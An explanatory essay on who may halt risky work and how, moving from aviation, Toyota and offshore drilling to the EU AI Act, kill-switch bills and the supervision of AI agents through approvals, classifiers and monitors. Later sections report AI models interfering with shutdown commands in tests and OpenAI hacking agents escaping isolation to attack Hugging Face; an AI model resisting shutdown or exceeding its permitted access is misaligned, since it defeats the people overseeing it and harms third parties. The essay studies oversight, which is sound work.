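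As in the cockpit, an item that requires a value, such as "70 kg", is harder to fake than one that requires a tick. Item 1 is the easiest to fake because a nurse can open the recommendation and copy its number, so the software should hide the recommended rate until she has entered her own. If the list takes two minutes, using it for all 50 infusions in a shift would take 100 minutes, and people would soon start reciting it without checking. The hospital could reserve it for new patients and large changes, which might mean six uses a shift, or 12 minutes.

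Some errors will pass every item on the checklist. If an update makes the program recommend 15% too much for everyone, this man's rate will be 805, which is within the 20% limit, and nothing at his bedside will look wrong. A pharmacist who compared a week's rates across the ward with those from before the update would see the shift.

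## Who may order a halt, and on what signs

*Stop authority* is a standing right to halt work without first asking permission. Suppose a pharmacist discovers that an update has raised every pump rate on the ward by 15%. She needs to stop the program quickly for all the patients, and a bedside checklist doesn't give her the right to do that. If she has stop authority, she can switch the program off and explain afterwards. Otherwise, she has to telephone colleagues until she finds someone who has it, while the pumps keep running at the wrong rates.

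Perez's four questions deal mainly with the moment of stopping. Anyone considering ordering a halt will also want to know what happens next and who decides when work can restart. Aviation, car manufacturing and oil drilling have settled these points differently.

### Three working forms

Airlines set limits for a safe approach to landing and check them at a series of points that IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* calls "gates". An airline might require that at 1,000 feet the aircraft is on the right path and at the right speed, with its gear and flaps set. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means climbing away instead of landing. Either pilot can make the call. The crew then decides whether to try again or fly somewhere else. They need a new clearance from the controllers, but no manager has to approve the second attempt.

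In Jeffrey Liker's account in *The Toyota Way* (2004), a Toyota assembly worker who spots a problem pulls the *andon cord* beside the line. A light comes on over the workstation, but the line keeps moving. The team leader has until the car reaches the next workstation, perhaps 15 to 30 seconds, to fix the problem and cancel the signal. Otherwise that segment of the line stops automatically. Small stocks of cars between segments let the rest of the factory keep working for several minutes.

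A Toyota worker's pull begins as a challenge and becomes a halt if nobody deals with it. The worker pulls once and doesn't have to argue, whereas a first officer has to become firmer each time the captain puts him off. The arrangement also keeps the average cost of a pull low. If a stopped segment costs $10,000 and leaders clear 95 of every 100 signals in time, a pull costs about $500 on average and takes half a minute of a leader's time.

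Hazardous industries use *stop-work authority*, which American regulators made compulsory for offshore drilling in 2013, three years after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Under the rule, anyone on the facility may stop a job, or refuse to do it, if it poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and the employer may not punish them for it. Anyone told to stop must do so at once, and the person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops safely. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the imminent risk is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

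| | Go-around | Andon cord | Offshore stop-work authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may halt | Either pilot | Any worker on the line | Anyone on the facility |
| Trigger | The aircraft is outside fixed limits at a set height | A problem the worker can't fix in time | Imminent risk of serious harm |
| What happens next | The crew climbs away | A leader comes, and the line stops if the problem remains | Everyone told to stop does so, and the person in charge of the job makes the stop safe |
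| Who decides on restart | The crew, with a new clearance | The team leader | The person with ultimate work authority |

Offshore, anyone may stop work, but only one person may restart it. This makes sense if a wrong halt wastes hours and a wrong restart can kill people. Many medical teams do something similar. In Pronovost's Michigan program, for example, staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step.

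### How often the right goes unused

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 96% of approaches stay within the limits for a stable approach. Of the other 4%, only about 3% end in a go-around. At those rates, a million approaches would include about 40,000 unstable ones, of which about 1,200 would end in a go-around and 38,800 would continue.

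Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports on a Foundation study of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway. Going around could have prevented 83% of them. However, just over half followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so fewer than half would have been prevented if every crew had followed the rules at the gates. The other crews needed a trigger that applied over the runway, with a few seconds left to act.

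Several explanations for why overseers stay silent don't fit these pilots well. The trigger for a go-around is clear, because the limits are numbers and the instruments display them. A go-around takes some fuel and a few minutes, and the airline bears most of that burden. Pride may matter, because everyone aboard notices that the first attempt failed, and a first officer may fear the captain's reaction. But captains also continue the approach, even though they have no one in the cockpit to fear.

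Experience may be a stronger influence than any of these. Suppose, with invented figures, that continuing an unstable approach adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident that costs $100 million, and that a go-around costs $1,000. Continuing then costs $5,000 on average, five times as much as a go-around. A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year will meet about 16 unstable ones, or 480 in a 30-year career. If he continues every time, he still has almost a 98% chance of never having such an accident, so his experience will probably seem to show that the rule is too strict.

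The pilot's airline sees thousands of times as many approaches as he does, so it can learn things from them that he can't. AIN (2017) reports that the Foundation's study found problems with management oversight as well as with pilots' decisions. If an airline records unstable approaches but never asks about them, it confirms the lesson the pilot has already drawn.

The report's other remedy was to make the rule easier to believe. According to Premium on Safety (2020), co-author William Curtis would let a crew slightly outside the guidance continue if they could reasonably expect to be within limits at the next gate. A good argument for this is that crews who ignore a limit when they are 3 knots too fast get used to ignoring it. But it weakens the position of the first officer, who has to dispute the captain's expectations instead of pointing to a number. A softer limit at a higher altitude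 probably needs to be backed by a firm one lower down that allows no discretion.

### The Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon's crew had stop-work authority before the 2013 rule. Transocean, which owned the rig, told its employees that they were obliged to stop unsafe work. On April 20, 2010, the crew was finishing an oil well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, describes how the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched the gauges for a rise, which would mean that oil or gas was getting in.

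The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second line into the well showed no flow, and after some discussion the men accepted that a harmless "bladder effect" explained the reading. About two hours later the well blew out, and 11 men died. The commission's experts found that this effect could not have caused the reading.

The people reading the gauges had persuaded themselves that the well was sound, so nobody used the authority to stop. In the halting rule, their *p* had fallen almost to zero. The commission found that no regulation and no BP or Transocean procedure covered how to interpret the test. A written rule to stop for any unexplained pressure would have settled the question without discussion.

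The well was also nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% of those questioned thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The survey is good evidence of fear on the rig, but weaker evidence that fear determined how anyone read the gauge. Cost and fear may have made people more willing to accept the comforting explanation without their noticing.

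The drillers had no clear signal to stop. The pilots have one but mostly ignore it, so a fixed limit probably also needs someone to ask the crew why they continued each time they pass it.

### When a halt does harm

A halt can itself be dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that airlines must understand the risks of go-arounds before they encourage more of them. Suppose a go-around carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. It is much safer than continuing an approach that adds a 1 in 20,000 chance, but more dangerous than continuing one that is a few knots fast and adds only a 1 in 200,000 chance. If airlines set the limits for continuing an approach too tightly, obeying them could cause accidents.

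In a chemical plant, Perez notes, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to stop the process in a particular order. The offshore rule deals with this by separating the instruction to stop from the job of making the stop safe. On the ward, any nurse could have the right to call for a halt, even without knowing how to shut the program down safely, and the pharmacist would then put each pump on its last confirmed rate.

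Needless halts also wear down people's goodwill. If every false alarm leads to half an hour of form-filling, the next person will hesitate to order a halt. At Toyota, a team leader can clear a false alarm in seconds, so the factory can tolerate many of them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and some medical devices. Article 14 covers what the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must build. Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organization that uses it. On a hospital ward, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the hospital.

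*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the law, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

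Paragraph 4 then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | On the ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Know that the program can't see bleeding |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a rate without checking it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know which units the rate is in |
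| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Type in her own rate |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch the program off, leaving the pumps at confirmed rates |

Item (b) is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. But it calls for awareness of automation bias, and teaching Skitka's students about the bias only partly protected them from it. The Act's definition is also narrow. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes it as overtrust in AI outputs. A nurse who misses bleeding because no alert sounded has no output to overtrust, so the item fits errors of commission better than errors of omission.

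Item (d) covers the override and item (e) the halt. None of the five items mentions a challenge, in which the system waits while someone else checks. A provider could comply with software that lets a nurse accept a rate, replace it or switch everything off, but not send the rate to a pharmacist. Items (a) and (c) might imply a challenge, since she can't detect an anomaly without information, but they don't require one.

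Perez objects that item (e) requires a stop button but doesn't define "safe state". He adds that no public authority has power over the button. The provider supplies it and the deployer's staff may press it, but the article doesn't specify what should prompt them to do so.

Paragraph 5 adds a second check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These people can come from the same organization and can include the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanatory recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

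The word "separately" matters because two people who work on the same output together may not check it independently, as Skitka's pairs showed. Two colleagues at neighboring desks could satisfy the law and still add little to each other's judgment.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

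### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, which on the ward would cover a form that records weight in pounds. An employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

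Paragraph 5 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, it must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. If a serious incident occurs, it must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

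This duty falls on the hospital rather than on the nurse. She may have seen the one wrong rate that gives reason for concern, but someone has to decide that her observation counts as the hospital's. The article doesn't specify who decides this, who may end the suspension, or on what evidence they may end it. The offshore rule covers the last two in one sentence.

Perez calls the trigger self-judging, because the organization that would lose by stopping decides whether there is reason to stop. That organization also depends on the provider for much of its information, including the instructions. The Act requires the parties to notify one another, but none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

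Article 26 makes one halt depend on an outside authority. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect generally need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. If they don't get it, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

Neither article's duties on high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

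| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education or policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Cooley also describes a longer deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Models lawfully on the market before their deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties if their design doesn't change significantly. Well into the 2030s, a hospital could therefore be using an older dosing program without the kind of stop button Article 14 describes.

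Many AI agents may never come under these articles. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends on the use their provider intends. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but one that runs an office vending machine, like the one Anthropic tested, probably wouldn't. Gardhouse et al. also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

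### Blame without control

Legal duties to oversee machines rest on the assumption that people can do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, for reasons familiar from experiments on automation bias.

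His second, more troubling objection is that if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it can be worse than useless, because it reassures everyone that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

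People often apply her phrase to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down instead of at the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a brake pedal and the authority to use it, and she bears some responsibility for looking away. But Uber had given her the kind of long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier.

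An overseer can lack control in two ways. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse, knew what was wrong with the sepsis alert but believed she couldn't override it, so more authority would have helped her. It wouldn't have helped Vasquez, who could already stop the car but wasn't paying attention when it mattered.

Defenders of human oversight reply that these are failures of particular jobs, and that better-designed jobs could avoid them. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), propose four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, which partly overlap with these conditions. An inspector could check much of this before anyone gets hurt by asking a nurse what she would do about a wrong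 alert and whether she would expect to get into trouble for doing it.

The intensive-care simulation gives the reply some support, because doctors with expertise and an unquestioned right to refuse stopped most of the unsafe doses, though they also rejected many safe ones. Green's own remedy allows for such oversight. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. A hospital would have a much better case if it could show that its staff catch a good share of errors, perhaps by planting some, than if it could show only that oversight is part of someone's job.

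Overseers also need some protection when they use their authority. Articles 14 and 26 give them a right to override but don't explicitly bar employers from punishing them for it. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which is different from refusing to follow an output.

In the United States, no federal statute specifically protects a nurse who overrides an algorithm. She must rely on contracts, hospital policy and older laws that were not written with software in mind. One of the more useful is the Texas "safe harbor" law for nurses. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can ask for a review by a committee of her peers, and the request protects her from retaliation. The law might well cover an order to follow a sepsis alert, but a nurse who dismissed the alert without requesting a review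 might not be protected.

The good-faith condition is worth keeping because, as the thyroid doctor's case showed, complete protection could make overseers override the system too readily. A workable law would protect a nurse who looked at the patient and recorded a reason, even if she turned out to be wrong, but not one who never looked at the patient.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

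Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents by a fixed set of rules, and he settled their disagreements by a procedure he had chosen in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

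| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system, by Perez's strict definition. For example, a security robot in a California shopping mall knocked into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over.

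A halt that prevents harm rarely makes the news and so rarely enters the database, which means the 80% is not the rate at which overseers fail. Suppose that 1,000 systems malfunction dangerously and their overseers stop 800 before they do any harm. Of the other 200, someone stops 40 late and nobody stops 160. If the database records only those 200, it will show no stop in 80% of incidents, even though people stopped 84% of the malfunctions.

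Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. The two models agreed about what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents. Because the right answer is usually "nothing", they would often have agreed by chance, and adjusting for this leaves only moderate agreement (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and changed the coding of five. Even if the coding errors were large, most incidents would still be ones in which nothing stopped the system.

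His explanation of the 972 cases is less secure. He concludes that in 340 of them someone could have stopped the system but didn't, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was feasible but not in place. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. But the models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. The rules also treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, and Perez acknowledges that this choice strongly affects the result.

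Where a stop was missing, the missing element was authority in 87% of cases involving systems that only produce outputs, but in 14% of cases involving systems that act over several steps with little supervision. The second figure comes from only 35 incidents. In 30 of them the missing element was technology, and 15 of those 30 involved vehicles. Giving more people the right to stop such systems won't help much until there is a reliable way to stop them.

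### Laws on stopping AI

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop, or to be able to stop, in seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law. The 40 include 13 American statutes on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. If those statutes were counted as one, the result would be seven of 28.

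He also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for instance, requires its motor vehicle regulator to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorization if the vehicle isn't in a safe condition. Aviation and medical-device regulators have similar powers. There is therefore more law on stopping AI than seven in 40 suggests, particularly for machines that already had a regulator.

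Only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's Act, the older of the two Korean laws and Vietnam's. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The trigger is clear, but the law leaves open which agency should act. In Vietnam, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension. The Californian law deals with a much smaller matter, giving a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's license if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

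The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that failed to become law, came closer to a complete stop rule because it specified the trigger, the halt and who would decide on a restart. If a companion chatbot's user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying. A human moderator would then have reviewed the messages and decided what to do next. The halt risked cutting off a distressed person mid-conversation, which could have caused harm if the moderator was slow to respond.

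When the US government wanted to stop an AI product, it had to use export controls, which were meant for something else. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that no harm had been shown. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass.

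It is hard to judge whether that halt was necessary, because the government didn't publish a specific security finding. The halt was certainly broader than the order required. A law that set the trigger and the restart conditions in advance might not have changed the decision, but it would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers of the most powerful AI systems to slow, suspend or shut them down, depending on the severity of the incident. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers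 would have to maintain the ability to carry out these orders, report incidents and preserve records for investigators.

The bill has gone to a House subcommittee, and Congress had not passed it when Perez published his survey on October 4. He regards it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez's main criticism of both bills is that an agent's program, model and tools may run on different companies' computers, and neither bill sets the order in which to stop them.

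## Halting AI agents

An agent's parts have to stop in the right order because some can keep working after others have stopped. Suppose the hospital where staff entered weights in pounds asks an AI agent to correct 1,000 patient records. For each record, the agent converts the weight to kilograms, saves it and messages a pharmacist. Partway through, it reaches a ward whose 100 records were already in kilograms and converts those too. The records now list a 70-kilogram man at 32 kilograms, so the dosing program cuts his blood thinner from 700 units an hour to about 320.

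The agent corrects a record every three seconds, but a nurse needs about 20 seconds to compare one with the patient's chart. If she takes a minute to notice the fault, 20 patients will have wrong weights. Small error rates also add up over many steps, as they do on a long checklist. If each correction has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a run of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

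Most agents are harder to follow than this one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's plans, tool calls and messages between components come faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Looking at steps one at a time can also mislead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes sequences in which each step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome.

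### Four ways to supervise an agent

The nurse could approve each correction before the agent makes it, or approve a plan at the start and leave the agent to carry it out. She could also watch the agent work and interrupt it if she chooses. Or the agent could prepare its corrections in batches of 50 and save each batch only after she has checked five records from it.

The table assumes that she needs five minutes to read a plan and a minute to notice a fault while watching.

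| How she supervises | Her time for a full run | Wrong weights saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves each correction | 5 hours 33 minutes | 0, if she is still paying attention |
| Approves the plan | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Watches and can interrupt | 50 minutes | 20 |
| Checks five records in each batch | 33 minutes | 0 |

The plan's mistake is easy to miss because "Convert the weights to kilograms" is a sensible instruction, and the plan never states its assumption that every weight is in pounds. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance in Ghosh's experiment, and they might have exposed the mistake here.

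Checking in batches works well here partly because the errors are clustered, so all five records she checks in the first bad batch are wrong. If only two records in a batch of 50 were wrong, a sample of five would include at least one of them about 19% of the time.

Watching works best when staff can undo the damage. The nurse can restore 20 weights from a backup, but if the agent were sending payments, she might not get the money back. Requiring approval makes sense for the few actions that nobody can reverse, with batches or monitoring for the rest. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, which is hard when an agent has general access to a computer and can take many kinds of action.

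### How people answer approval requests

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026).

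Anthropic blames *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from approving many requests when nearly all are harmless. The approval rate alone can't confirm this, because a careful user would also approve about 97% of an agent's requests if 97% were fine. The rise since March could mean that the agent had improved.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned. A vendor paid 1,053 people to use an AI agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. According to the blog Hyrax, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

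The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, because about five out of six testers let the command through even early in a session. They may not have understood the command, or they may have clicked through from the beginning. Paid testers also had less to lose than developers with their own files at risk, so the 13.6% may be lower than the rate in ordinary work.

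Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its individual requests, according to Vonk. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. To compare attention fairly, a researcher would have to plant the same danger in plans and in individual requests.

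### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic responded with *auto mode*, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions and makes most approval decisions in place of the user. The company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from August 14, 2026.

In the commissioned test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, requiring both to approve would raise the catch rate only to about 90.5%. That small gain is a strong argument against making a person approve every step. The test is weaker evidence for the classifier in general, because Anthropic sells the product and chose the test, and an agent's real mistakes may be harder to recognize than planted commands.

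Readers also need the false-rejection rate to interpret the catch rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. In every 10,000 commands, it would block on average about 100 harmless ones and 0.89 dangerous ones.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in one session, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max*. At a 1% false-block rate, a session of about 2,000 harmless commands would reach the limit of 20 through false alarms alone. The user would then have to start approving commands late in a long job. She might be less tired than someone who had answered every request, but she would know less about what the agent had done.

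TecnoAndroid also describes a small trial in which the agent raised a doubt. Someone asked it to delete backups left from a migration "months ago", but the folder held files created a few hours earlier. The agent noticed the difference and offered several options, with the default being to wait for the user to check. It was challenging the user, and it gave a specific reason to look again. One trial can't show how often agents do this.

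When a classifier approves an AI agent's actions, somebody still has to check the classifier. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may leave people struggling to understand and verify the oversight. Anthropic could test the classifier by planting dangerous commands in ordinary sessions, as a hospital could plant wrong doses to test its checks, and publish the results over time.

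### How often users interrupt

Many experienced users had already stopped approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures predate the August change of default, so they are weak evidence of how many people now let the agent run without step-by-step approval.

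Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. This suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent work and interrupting it when necessary. People who approve every action have less reason to interrupt because they can refuse a bad action before it happens.

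A user may interrupt the agent for reasons other than safety, such as to add a detail or because she has changed her mind. The figures also leave out the cases that matter most here, in which the user should have interrupted and didn't.

A monitor can watch an agent's whole run for the user. OpenAI built one in 2026 after a model designed to work for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use and the company paused access. The monitor reviews each action and the sequence as a whole, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then looks at what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

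The nurse could use something similar, a monitor that compares each new weight with the patient's last one. It would detect that the recorded weights of adults across the ward had fallen by more than half overnight, even though each correction followed the instructions. She also wouldn't have to watch for 50 minutes, which Bainbridge's work suggests she would do badly.

OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The test is fairly rough because the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behavior in each replay. OpenAI has also been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often, which is reasonable if users are to take its alerts seriously, but this could let some real problems through.

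### What keeps going after the program ends

Suppose that the nurse notices the falling weights and closes the agent's window. At least four things may still be wrong.

The agent has already sent messages, and pharmacists may be acting on them. Closing the program doesn't recall the messages, and sending a retraction helps only the pharmacists who read it before changing a dose.

After an agent's program is closed, its *credentials*, the passwords or digital keys that let it into the records, still work, so any other program with a copy can keep making changes. The agent may also have started *sub-agents*, further agents that each do part of the job. If it assigned one to each ward, closing the first program could leave a dozen others converting weights.

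Restarting an agent that was halted partway through a correction can make a correct record wrong. Suppose the agent had just changed a weight from 154 pounds to 70 kilograms but hadn't yet marked the record as done. When restarted, it will read the 70 as pounds, convert it again and save 32.

Stopping every copy of the agent prevents more patients from being affected, but it doesn't make the ward safe, because the dosing program is still setting pumps by the wrong weights. Staff would have to put each affected pump on its last confirmed rate, restore the old weights from a backup and weigh any patient whose record remained in doubt.

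Halting an agent depends largely on preparation. Bengio and colleagues include interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, along with *least privilege* (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability. The last three also affect how well a halt works. If the agent had a key that worked only for the wards on its list, the hospital could cancel that key without locking out the nurses. If every sub-agent carried the same job number, staff could find them all, and they could use a log of changes to see which weights to restore.

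### Immediate and ordered stops

Factories have long had to decide whether to cut a machine's power at once or bring it to rest first. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three *stop categories*. The last column of the table applies them to the records agent by analogy, since the standard covers machinery.

| Category | What happens to a machine | What would happen to the agent |
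| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It loses power immediately | It loses its access immediately, even in the middle of a correction |
| 1 | It comes to rest under control, then loses power | It finishes or undoes the current correction, then loses its access |
| 2 | It comes to rest under control and keeps its power | It finishes or undoes the current correction, then waits with its access intact |

Whether category 0 is safest depends on the machine. A heavy roller that loses power may keep spinning for a minute, whereas its motor could have braked it in a few seconds. The standard therefore allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1. It doesn't allow category 2, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine without a separate command.

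Whether the agent should stop immediately or in an orderly way depends on what happens during the extra seconds an orderly stop takes. Suppose that an immediate stop leaves one half-finished correction that costs $500 to sort out, while an orderly stop takes another nine seconds, in which the agent saves three more wrong weights. If staff can fix each wrong weight for $100, the orderly stop costs $300 and is cheaper. If each wrong weight carries enough risk to a patient to cost $1,000 on average, the orderly stop costs $3,000 and the immediate stop is cheaper.

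Good design can make this choice easier. The records system could treat each correction as a *transaction*, saving either every part of a change or none of it. An immediate stop would then leave no record half changed, though it couldn't recall a message already sent.

A pause by OpenAI's monitor resembles a category 2 stop, which halts a machine but leaves its power on, because the session can continue once the user has checked it. A pause suits cases where it is unclear whether anything is wrong. If an agent may be out of control, however, a pause that leaves all its credentials working has the same weakness as leaving a halted machine's power on, and the hospital should follow it with a full stop.

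An ordered stop also shouldn't depend on the agent to clean up after itself. It must rely on controls outside the model, because some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, as Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reported in 2025.

### The halt at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some reached the open internet. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

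Perez reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The victim therefore acted first, before OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

The halting rule helps explain why Hugging Face acted when so many overseers don't. Hugging Face bore the whole loss instead of a thousandth of it. It had clear authority over its own computers, and shutting out an unknown intruder offends nobody. It could act without understanding the agents or even knowing they were agents.

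A victim can halt agents only on its own systems. Hugging Face could protect itself, but it couldn't shut down programs running on OpenAI's computers. The agents had also broken into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Each victim would have had to discover its own intrusion, whereas OpenAI could in principle have stopped all the agents at once. But days passed before OpenAI traced the attack to the agents.

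Forlini reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then brought work back in stages. Jobs involving Astra, its most advanced model, stayed paused until staff had moved them to environments that met a higher security standard, starting with safety research. OpenAI also said that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run. Like the offshore rule, this halt had conditions for restarting, but OpenAI set them itself after the event.

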